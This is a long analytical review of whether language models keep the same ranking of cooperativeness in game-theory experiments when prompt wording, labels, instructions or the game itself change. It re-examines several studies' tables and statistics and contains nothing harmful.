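The most careful test of labels is in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had two Llama and two Qwen models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. They changed the prompt step by step, first removing a hint that mutual defection is the equilibrium, then removing the game's name, then doubling every payoff and adding 1, and finally replacing the labels. The table shows how often the first player cooperated; the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

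| Prompt | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No hint | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

With the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models all cooperate too close to 100% of the time to rank. The only clear gap is between them and Llama-3 8B, which defects in almost every round when the game is named. With the same labels, Llama-3 8B cooperated in about half its choices when the game had no name, and in all of them when the payoffs were also changed, which closed the gap. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos infer that it defects because it recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma, not because it has worked out the payoffs.

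With the labels Circle and Square, the smallest model ranks first and the order looks almost reversed. But each rate averages only three to five games, and results varied widely between games. Llama-3 8B's rate had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Even the widest gap in the row, 36 points between Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, is less than two standard errors. The 98-point gap therefore disappeared in this experiment, but the results don't establish a new order.

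Three models tied at 100% cooperation in the named game, which may have hidden real differences between them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated six dilemmas with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. In these, Llama-3 70B cooperated about 20% of the time, Qwen2.5 32B 7% and Qwen2.5 72B less than 1%. Llama-3 70B ranked first among the three in five of the six games and tied for first in the other. Because the payoffs also differed from those of the original game, the result can't isolate the effect of the new labels.

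### When the labels swap meanings

Kenneth Ong's *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* compares GPT-4o with Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, on the first move of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the flipped version described earlier, "defect" is the cooperative action. One of Ong's three wordings named the game, another left out the name, and the third called it a "competition", labelled the actions X and Y, and replaced years in prison with dollars lost. The models gave 20 answers in each condition, either immediately or after reasoning.

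Ong reports how often the models chose "defect" or Y. Scored by payoff instead, the cooperation rates are as follows.

| Wording | Payoffs | GPT-4o, at once | Mistral-Nemo, at once | GPT-4o, after reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named game | flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No name | usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
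| No name | flipped | 70% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
| X and Y | usual | 75% | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| X and Y | flipped | 70% | 90% | 100% | 75% |

When the models answered immediately, which one cooperated more depended on the game. GPT-4o was 70 points ahead in the flipped game without a name, and Mistral-Nemo was ahead in both X-and-Y games. Across those two games, GPT-4o chose the cooperative action 29 times in 40 and Mistral-Nemo 38 times in 40, a gap of almost three standard errors. This is a rank reversal by the definition given earlier.

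The reversal probably reflects how Mistral-Nemo reads the prompt more than how cooperative it is. In the game without a name, it answered "cooperate" 20 times out of 20 whether that word meant helping the partner or exploiting them. It seems to have followed the word and ignored the payoffs. If we scored that game by the word, Mistral-Nemo would be level with GPT-4o or ahead of it in all six conditions, and the reversal would disappear. Scoring by payoff is still right, but a model that doesn't use the payoffs has no settled attitude to them that the score could measure.

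After reasoning, GPT-4o was ahead in all four conditions that were not tied, though only the 25-point gap in the last row exceeds the noise. Mistral-Nemo's defection rate with X and Y was 11%, which is impossible with 20 answers, so at least one reply must be missing.

### A public goods game retold as a community project

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had sets of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members reward and punish one another. It then decided how many tokens to put into its group's common pot.

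Two models replayed the game as a "community project initiative", in which members "invest" tokens and the group with punishments is called the Accountable Group. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original version and 94.0% in the retelling. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 26.9% in the original. It contributed somewhat more in the retelling, where free-riding (contributing 5 tokens or fewer) fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of its choices.

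The order held in the retelling. Llama gave 18.8 tokens on average, while o1-mini could have averaged at most 13.1, given its free-riding rate. That maximum assumes that o1-mini gave exactly 5 tokens whenever it was free-riding and all 20 whenever it was not.

A change in the order would have been surprising, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose these two models to represent opposite patterns, one sustaining cooperation and the other abandoning it. Comparing DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were in the same study, would have been a harder test. They contributed between 13.7 and 14.9 tokens in the original game, so a modest difference in how they responded to the story could have reordered them.

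The retelling was also run only once per model, compared with five times for the original, so some of o1-mini's change may be due to chance. In the new prompt, the model was told to choose a group by thinking about what was best for itself "and potentially for the community's overall success". That hint could have reduced the free-riding even without the story.

### One vote in two wordings

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) made a much larger comparison. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if most others choose A. In the first wording, "you will survive" if you choose A and may die if you choose B. The second wording describes the groups instead, and includes the fact that everyone survives if more than half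 choose B.

Across all the models, the share of B answers rose from 4.3% under the first wording to 68.8% under the second. The table gives the share for each family.

| Family | Models | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% |
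| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

The two orderings are roughly reversed (rho = -0.63), although six families tie at zero under the first wording. Excluding replies that chose neither option does not change rho. Excluding DeepSeek, which chose B most often under the first wording and least often under the second, weakens it to -0.49.

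Differences in sensitivity alone can produce an inversion like this. If one wording pushes nearly every family towards 0% and the other towards 100%, a family that hardly reacts to either will rank near the top under the first and near the bottom under the second. DeepSeek's rate moved by only 10 points, and Mistral's by 100. DeepSeek's change in rank therefore reflects how little it responds to these wordings, and is not evidence that it becomes selfish when the prompt mentions the group.

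The families are groups of models. If every answer were independent, 19 of the 55 pairs of families would show a clear reversal. But each model answered 20 times at a low temperature, so its answers tend to repeat and carry much less information than answers from 20 different models would. DeepSeek's 15 votes for B under the first wording could all have come from one of its three models. Families also differ in how many of their models reason before answering. Under the second wording, models with reasoning switched on chose B in 25% of their answers and the others in 81%, so a family with many reasoning models would rank low for that reason alone.

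Wang and Zhang's assumption that B is the cooperative choice is also debatable. If everyone chooses A, nobody dies. Someone who votes for B takes a risk to protect other B voters, which is generous if there are any but pointless otherwise. The data are therefore good evidence that rewording a risky vote can reverse the order of model families, but weaker evidence about how individual models rank in cooperativeness.

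### Experiments that report the shift without the order

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has a design that could answer the question well. Models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma under standard, moralized and risk-focused wordings, with 30 runs per condition. They play against another model and against four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, random choice, constant cooperation and constant defection.

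However, the study's main measure gives the size of a change but not its direction. For games between two models, it is the absolute difference between the cooperation rates under two wordings. If Model A rises from 60% to 80% and Model B falls from 70% to 50%, both have a sensitivity of 20 points, even though A started behind B and finished ahead. Readers need the rates themselves to recover the order.

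*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests which pairs of wordings produce significantly different cooperation in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, but ranking models requires comparing them with each other.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business story with one about friends sharing something, across three models and four games. It uses cooperation rates reconstructed from published work instead of new runs. The friendly story raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points overall. This average doesn't show how much each model's cooperation rose, so we can't tell from it whether the models kept their order.

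As early as 2023, Lorè and Heydari compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 across stories to separate the effect of a game's structure from that of its context. Developers have since replaced all three models several times, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested how four newer models respond to instructions about their attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies for an aggressive player, 25 for a cooperative one and 25 for a neutral one, rather than choosing moves directly. A model from the same developer turned the strategies into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows how often strategies cooperated with others written by the same model with the same attitude.

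| Model | Aggressive | Cooperative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

Three of the four models are within 0.1 points of one another when they write neutral strategies, which is too close to rank them by default cooperativeness. Under the aggressive instruction, the same three differ by up to 41 points. The instruction may expose a difference in cooperativeness that was hidden when all three scored near the maximum, or Gemini 3.1 Pro may follow the instruction less strictly. The cooperation rate alone can't show which explanation is right for this or any other instruction to be selfish.

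Averaging over all opponents makes the ordering look more stable than it is. On that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first, Claude second, Gemini 2.5 Flash third and GPT last under all three attitudes. But each model's cooperative and neutral strategies also play against its own aggressive ones, and cooperate less often when they do. Claude's neutral strategies, for instance, cooperated 99% of the time with cooperative strategies and 29% of the time with aggressive ones. All three orderings therefore largely reflect how aggressive each model's aggressive strategies are.

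Zúñiga Bolívar also varied how the prompt asked for a strategy. The default prompt used the language of game theory, a prose prompt presented a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and a third prompt had the model criticize and rewrite its default strategy. The published cooperation rates cover only the default prompt, but the published payoffs can be used to estimate them for the other two. If two players average *P* points per round, with *P* no higher than 2.5, their cooperation rate must lie between (*P* - 1) / 3 and (*P* - 1) / 2. The rate is at the low end if they never cooperated in the same round and at the high end if neither cooperated without the other. All four models' published rates for the default prompt fall within these ranges.

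| Aggressive strategies by | Default | Prose | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 34–50% | 39–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10–15% | 16–24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 33–49% | 2–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8–12% | 48–72% |

Here the order does change. GPT's aggressive strategies cooperate less than Gemini 2.5 Flash's under the default prompt, much more under the prose prompt, and less again after rewriting. Claude moves from last place to first or second after rewriting its strategies. The gaps are large, but each figure comes from a single set of 25 strategies, and Zúñiga Bolívar did not generate a second set to see how much the results vary. Differences in the models' coding ability could also contribute.

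Zúñiga Bolívar ranks the models by a simulation of evolution, in which attitudes that score well spread through a population of 12 players. GPT-5.4 Mini is the most cooperative by this measure, because its cooperative strategies took over the population in 53% of runs with the default prompt and 70% after rewriting. With the prose prompt, they took over in 45% of runs, slightly below Claude's 48%. The measure depends on how well a model's cooperative strategies compete against its own aggressive ones, so a model can score well by writing weak aggressive strategies. GPT's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones with the default prompt.

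### Told to reason first

Telling a model to think before answering is a fairer test than telling it to be aggressive, because it doesn't tell the model how much to cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had models play their named Prisoner's Dilemma by answering with one word, reasoning step by step or reasoning in private. They report the results of these games as a distance from mutual defection, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. Half that distance is the cooperation rate if both players cooperate equally often.

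| Instruction | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one word | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reason step by step | 2% | 0% | 22% | 15% |
| Reason in private | 22% | 47% | 42% | 67% |

Llama-3 70B goes from joint first to last when it reasons step by step. It falls two points below Llama-3 8B, which is more than the sampling noise but amounts to one cooperative choice in a 50-round game. The gap that opens between Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B matters more in practice, as the two are level at 100% with one-word answers. With private reasoning, Llama-3 8B is last again, although its gap from Qwen2.5 32B is within the noise because Qwen2.5 32B's games varied so much.

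Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim to have found an ordering inside the models that matches the models' behaviour. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each stage of processing into the words it would be most likely to produce at that point. At the last stage, the probability of cooperating was 39% for Llama-3 8B, 59% for Qwen2.5 72B and 82% for Llama-3 70B. They report that the three models' cooperation follows the same order when the models reason step by step.

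The paper describes Llama-3 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but by the paper's own definition it is mutual defection. The correct order, from least to most cooperative, is Llama-3 70B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, which has a rho of -0.5 with the internal measure. Three models are too few for that figure to mean much, but the result doesn't support the claim that the internal ranking predicts behaviour under this instruction. The internal measure fits the one-word answers better, since both larger models cooperate fully there and Llama-3 8B does not.

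### Told to think about other people

The best evidence of an order that survives a change of instructions comes from a simulated city. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had copies of one model play 225 residents who could move between nine neighbourhoods. Residents are happiest in a half-full neighbourhood, and they prefer one slightly over half full to one slightly under. A resident can therefore gain by moving somewhere crowded even when the move makes the city as a whole worse off.

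Li and colleagues varied how much strategic guidance the prompt gave. The introduction to the first version didn't mention other decision-makers. The second version told the model that other residents were deciding too and asked it to consider what they might do. The third also asked it to consider how its actions would affect what they did. In half the simulations, residents could post messages on a public board. The table gives the share of moves that were altruistic, meaning they raised the city's total satisfaction without raising the mover's own.

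| Model | No board: first prompt | second | third | Board: first prompt | second | third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 53.8% | 41.2% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.1% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 33.4% | 53.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.5% | 31.2% | 29.5% | 20.0% | 6.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| o1-mini | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
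| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The order barely changes from one prompt to another. The average rho between the three prompts is 0.93 without the board and 0.96 with it. Li and colleagues divide the models into "Altruistic Optimizers" (Gemini and the two DeepSeek models) and "Adaptive Egoists" (the other three), and the two groups separate perfectly in the first three columns.

The ordering breaks down when residents can post messages. Qwen then made a larger share of altruistic moves than DeepSeek-V3.1 under two of the three prompts. The message board changes the game by giving residents a new way to influence one another, so this result doesn't show that the ordering is unstable across framings. But the two groups hold across all six conditions only when measured by the city's total satisfaction. Gemini and both DeepSeek models always reached the maximum, and the others never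 did.

The groups also match the counts of selfish moves poorly. Qwen, an "egoist", made none without the board, while DeepSeek-R1 made more selfish moves than o1-mini under two of the three prompts. Many of Qwen's moves harmed both itself and the city, which looks more like a failure to understand the situation than egoism.

Many of the percentages may also be based on only a few moves. Under the second prompt without the board, 53.8% of Gemini's moves were altruistic and 38.5% helped both itself and the city, which would fit 7 and 5 moves out of 13. The swap between Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 under the third prompt could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these two and the three "egoists" is too large for that.

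Li and colleagues conclude that the tendencies are intrinsic to the models and do not depend on the prompt. Their three prompts are a narrow basis for that conclusion, because all three describe the same city with the same formulas and have the model weigh the same rewards. None of them changes the story or the names of the choices.

Different models can interpret even a single word in a prompt differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests nine models in one-shot dilemmas. The prompt tells each model what percentage of similarity there is between the other player's decision-making and its own, and instructs it to maximize its points.

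The researchers abandoned an earlier version of the sentence about similarity because the models interpreted "similar" differently. The new version specifies that the percentage describes how similarly the two players reason about the same strategic problem. With the earlier wording, a gap between two models' cooperation rates could have come from these different interpretations, and clarifying the word could have changed which model cooperated more.

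### The results by study

In the table below, "kept" means the models stayed in broadly the same order, and "broken" means some changed places by more than noise would explain. "Undecidable" means the order couldn't be compared because cooperation rates were at the floor or ceiling, too noisy, or missing. Studies that used two separate kinds of framing have a row for each.

| Study | Models | Framings | Order |
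|---|---|---|---|
| *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play*, labels and wording | 4 | 5 | Undecidable: ceiling, then noise |
| *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play*, reasoning | 4 | 3 | Undecidable: one tiny reversal near the floor |
| *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions* | 2 | 6 | Broken when answering at once, kept after reasoning |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 2 | 2 | Kept, by models from opposite ends of the scale |
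| Wang and Zhang | 82, in 11 families | 2 | Broken for families, undecidable for single models |
| *Same Game, Different Story* | 3 | 2 | Undecidable: pooled results |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, attitudes | 4 | 3 | Undecidable: ceiling |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, ways of asking | 4 | 3 | Broken for aggressive strategies |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 3 | Kept |
| Cobben and colleagues, story or bare matrix | 14 | 2 | Kept in Chicken, broken in the Stag Hunt, undecidable in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
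| Han and colleagues, language and payoff size | 5, plus 1 reported separately | 50 | Broken between many single prompts, steadier in averages |

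## Whether the ordering carries over to other games, to aggression and to fairness

Unlike a change of framing, a new game changes the incentives. The models' order could therefore stay the same in every rewording of the Prisoner's Dilemma and still fail to predict which models trust a partner with money, give way in a standoff or offer a fair split. The correlations, variance shares and adjusted rates below are this report's calculations unless credited to a study.

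### Twenty-five models in ten cooperation games

Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games covering cooperation, coordination, trust, fairness, bargaining, auctions, risk and strategic reasoning. The prompts state the payoffs in sentences and label the actions with one of six neutral letter pairs, such as J and F. A program chose the letters and their listing order at random. This guards against the labelling and ordering biases described earlier, but the ranking therefore comes from one framing with almost no story. Affonso registered further conditions with cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts, which would have tested whether the ranking stays the same when the framing changes, but did not run them at scale.

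The cooperation rates of 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 are averages over ten games, although the paper sometimes calls them Prisoner's Dilemma rates. Four of the ten are Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. In the other three, players share a limited resource, split a restaurant bill equally whatever they order, or decide whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them go. The bar game has no obviously cooperative choice.

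The models differed much more in cooperation than in coordination or strategic reasoning. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic reasoning and about 0.52 for cooperation. The models were so close in coordination that there is little order to compare with their cooperation ranking.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the main predictor of how cooperative a model is. Developers account for about 40% of the variance in the 25 models' cooperation rates. But randomly dividing the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, and more than one in ten such divisions would account for at least as much as the real developers do. The rates of OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

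### Some models had more cooperative opponents

Sixteen of the models, mostly small ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including the four most cooperative Claude models, played only fixed strategies, once per combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do, so the two groups' rates are not directly comparable.

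In the published figures, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 68% of its moves from the second round on, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Part of this gap may come from their opponents, who had cooperated before 72% of Opus's moves but only 50% of Haiku's. After an opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time and Haiku 68.5%. After a defection, the rates were 4.5% and 5.1%. If Haiku had responded in the same way to opponents as cooperative as Opus's, its overall rate would have been 51%, and the gap would have shrunk from about 31 points to 17.

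This adjustment probably overcorrects, because Opus may have prompted some of its opponents' cooperation by cooperating first. Still, a good part of the gap between Anthropic's large and small models may come from the opponents they faced. The 16 smaller models are also not perfectly comparable with one another. Their averages rest on 262 to 616 trials, so they probably cover different mixes of games and opponents.

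Missing answers are a smaller worry because unreadable replies made up less than 1% of replies from every model and in every game, and Affonso excluded them instead of counting them as defections.

### Trust, bargaining and the last round

In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Affonso reports that trust follows the same pattern as cooperation, with an index ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

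The seven developers' averages rank similarly on cooperation and trust only if we leave out Meta, whose single model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the lowest average for cooperation and the highest for trust. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.21 with Meta and 0.94 without it. Llama was also unusual in that it cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2%) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%), which rewards opponents for defecting. In the bare Stag Hunt of GT-HarmBench, it chose more or less at random.

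Bargaining seems to be less closely related to cooperation. In the Nash demand game, two players each ask for a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. When models played one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the tokens, and Affonso found no connection between these demands and the models' cooperation rates.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The paper gives no correlation, and it reports that Anthropic's models asked for only 32% to 41% while OpenAI's newest models asked for more. That looks like a connection, at least when comparing those two developers. A low demand is also hard to interpret, because a selfish model that expects a greedy opponent should ask for little rather than risk getting nothing.

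The models differ more sharply in the last round. Every prompt stated that there would be ten rounds, so a player can defect in round 10 without retaliation.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
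| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro was almost as cooperative as Claude Opus 4.6 in round 9. Gemini 3 Pro's overall cooperation rate was more than 50 points higher than GPT-5 Nano's, but the two were level in round 10, after which no rounds remained.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, and notes that their written reasoning still mentions fairness in the last round. Affonso also allows that the models may not realize the last round is different. The sharp drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate suggests that at least one of the four models sometimes does realize this.

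### Newer models reverse the order of their developers

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, and Google's became more so.

| | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

All six belong to the group of 16, so differences in opponents are less of a problem here. OpenAI is 42 points ahead in the first column, and Google is 50 points ahead in the last. OpenAI's models were therefore more cooperative than Google's in one generation and less cooperative in another, under the same neutral prompts.

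The larger models don't follow these trends. OpenAI's fell from 53.7% (GPT-4.1) to 23.0% (GPT-5.3), then rose to 48.4% (GPT-5.4). Google's fell from 56.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 35.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The paper leaves out this decline when it cites Gemini 3 Pro as evidence of Google's upward trend. The direction of the last change would not have predicted the next model's place in the ranking.

Reasoning before answering doesn't explain a model's rank either. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). In Wang and Zhang's one-shot vote, by contrast, models with reasoning switched on were far less likely to choose the option the researchers counted as cooperative. In a repeated game, a model that reasons can also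 work out why cooperating benefits it.

The comparison is incomplete. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, the two least cooperative models, as models without thinking, but GPT-5 models normally reason out of the user's sight, so these two may well have been reasoning.

### Seven models in two studies

Seven of these models also appear in GT-HarmBench, the set of high-stakes stories by Cobben and colleagues. In the table, the repeated-game column shows the individual cooperation rate from Affonso, and the other columns show joint rates from GT-HarmBench.

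| Model | Repeated games, neutral letters | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, story | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, bare matrix | One-shot Stag Hunt, bare matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% | 0% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% | 8% | 22% |
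| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% | 0% | 52% |

The first two columns correlate only weakly (rho = 0.36). Claude Opus 4.5 comes first in both, but the two Gemini models score about 50 points above GPT-5 Mini in the repeated games and about 50 points below it in the stories. Llama moves from fifth place to second. Seven of the 21 pairs of models swap places, all by more than sampling noise.

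These reversals can't be attributed to framing alone, because the studies differ in much more than wording. One uses repeated games with a visible history, and the other uses single decisions. One averages over ten games and many opponents, while the other has each model play a copy of itself.

The difference between individual and joint rates can't explain the main reversal. GPT-5 Mini's individual rate in the stories must have been at least 66%, while the method used earlier puts Gemini 3 Flash's at no more than 59% and Gemini 3 Pro's at no more than 54.5%.

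The bare one-shot games help separate the effect of repetition from that of the story. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both score 0% in them. Adding a story raises GPT-5 Mini to 66% but Gemini 3 Flash to only 18%. Repeating the game with neutral letters instead of a story raises Gemini 3 Flash to 57% but GPT-5 Mini to only 6%. Gemini 3 Flash seems to respond mainly to the prospect of future rounds, and GPT-5 Mini mainly to what the story puts at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 responds strongly to both, which would explain why it leads both rankings.

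### Why a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resembles a Stag Hunt

Game theory gives a reason why repetition might favour different models from those that cooperate in a single game. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can only play tit-for-tat or always defect. The table gives the first player's total score.

| | Other player uses tit-for-tat | Other player always defects |
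|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points each per round, or 30 in total. A defector facing tit-for-tat earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while the tit-for-tat player earns 0 in the first round and 9 after it. Always defecting is therefore no longer the best choice regardless of what the other player does. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, mutual cooperation earns the most, and cooperating alone earns the least.

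The last column of the earlier table fits this explanation. The three models with the highest scores in the bare Stag Hunt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also the three most cooperative in the repeated games among the six models with both scores. Across these six, scores in the repeated games correlate with those in the bare Stag Hunt (rho = 0.71) and the Prisoner's Dilemma stories (rho = 0.54). Two unrelated orderings of six models would share the same top three 1 time in 20, and choosing this comparison after seeing the data makes the match even weaker evidence. The explanation still needs testing on new models, for example by having them play one-shot and repeated versions of both games with the same neutral labels.

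### Whether separate games measure the same thing

GT-HarmBench also allows a comparison between games with the prompt style held constant. Among the 14 models compared earlier, the order in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories correlates equally with the orders in the Chicken and Stag Hunt stories (rho = 0.45 for both). Between Chicken and the Stag Hunt, rho is only 0.06. Cobben and colleagues describe some tendency for models that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma to defect in Chicken too, and the data would not support a much stronger claim.

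Two models illustrate why the rankings differ between games. Qwen3 8B is last in Chicken, with 36% cooperation, but joint first in the Stag Hunt, with 85%. Gemini 3 Flash scores 91% in Chicken and 85% in the Stag Hunt but 18% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini's scores are roughly what we would expect from a player who cooperates whenever it could be in their own interest. Giving way in Chicken avoids the worst outcome, and cooperating in the Stag Hunt is best if the other player does the same. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one of the three games in which a player always does worse by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The word "cooperation" therefore covers caution in Chicken, trust in the Stag Hunt and willingness to make a sacrifice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

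Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, looked for common dimensions directly. They had ten open-weight models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, play five games against one another, with 300 single-round repetitions of each matchup. From four of the games, they computed seven scores for each model:

- how often it refused to give way in Chicken
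- how far it held back its output in a Cournot duopoly, where two firms each choose how much to produce and extra output lowers the price for both
- how much more it produced than its opponent
- how often it took the cooperative option in the Stag Hunt
- how often both players took that option
- how high it bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid
- how close its bids were to what the item was worth to it

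Mammadli and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured 43% of the variation. Models that scored high on it refused to give way, overproduced and bid high, and tended to avoid the risky cooperative option in the Stag Hunt. The researchers interpret this component as competitiveness and the second, which captured another 26%, as trust in the opponent.

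There are two reasons to doubt that the 69% total shows a few broad dispositions running through many games. With only ten models, two components would capture roughly 60% by chance even if the seven scores were completely unrelated. Also, two of the scores come from the same output choices and two from the same Stag Hunt choices. This overlap raises the total even if nothing carries over from one game to another.

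The published loadings, which describe how strongly each score contributes to each component, can also be used to estimate the correlations between games. Models that held back their output in the duopoly were hardly more likely to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, with an estimated correlation between about 0.05 and 0.25. Models that refused to give way in Chicken cooperated less in both of the other games, with estimated correlations of about -0.4 for the duopoly and -0.5 for the Stag Hunt. These estimates are imprecise because there are only ten models. They suggest that competitiveness may carry over somewhat, but not that the models differ along a single scale of cooperativeness that would put them in the same order in every game.

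The number of repetitions needed to rank models also depends on the game. Mammadli and colleagues checked how often a smaller sample put a pair of models in the same order as all 300 repetitions did. The order matched for 95% of pairs with 20 repetitions in the duopoly, but it took 200 in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a budget among several battlefields. Colonel Blotto needed more because nearly every model divided the budget evenly. A researcher who uses the same sample size for every game may therefore find disagreement between games that comes only from noise in one of them.

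### The profiles of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) has the longest run of comparisons between the same developers. It reports seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most had five phases and began with two copies of each language model and of ten classic strategies, with players that scored well in one phase receiving more copies in the next. All the models were instructed, in identical prompts, to maximize their own total score and to give a short explanation followed by C or D.

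The tournaments differed mainly in the probability that a match would end after each round. The earliest models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the later ones GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the last tournament.

| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | |
| Earlier models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | |
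| Later models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | |
| Later models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | |
| Later models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | |
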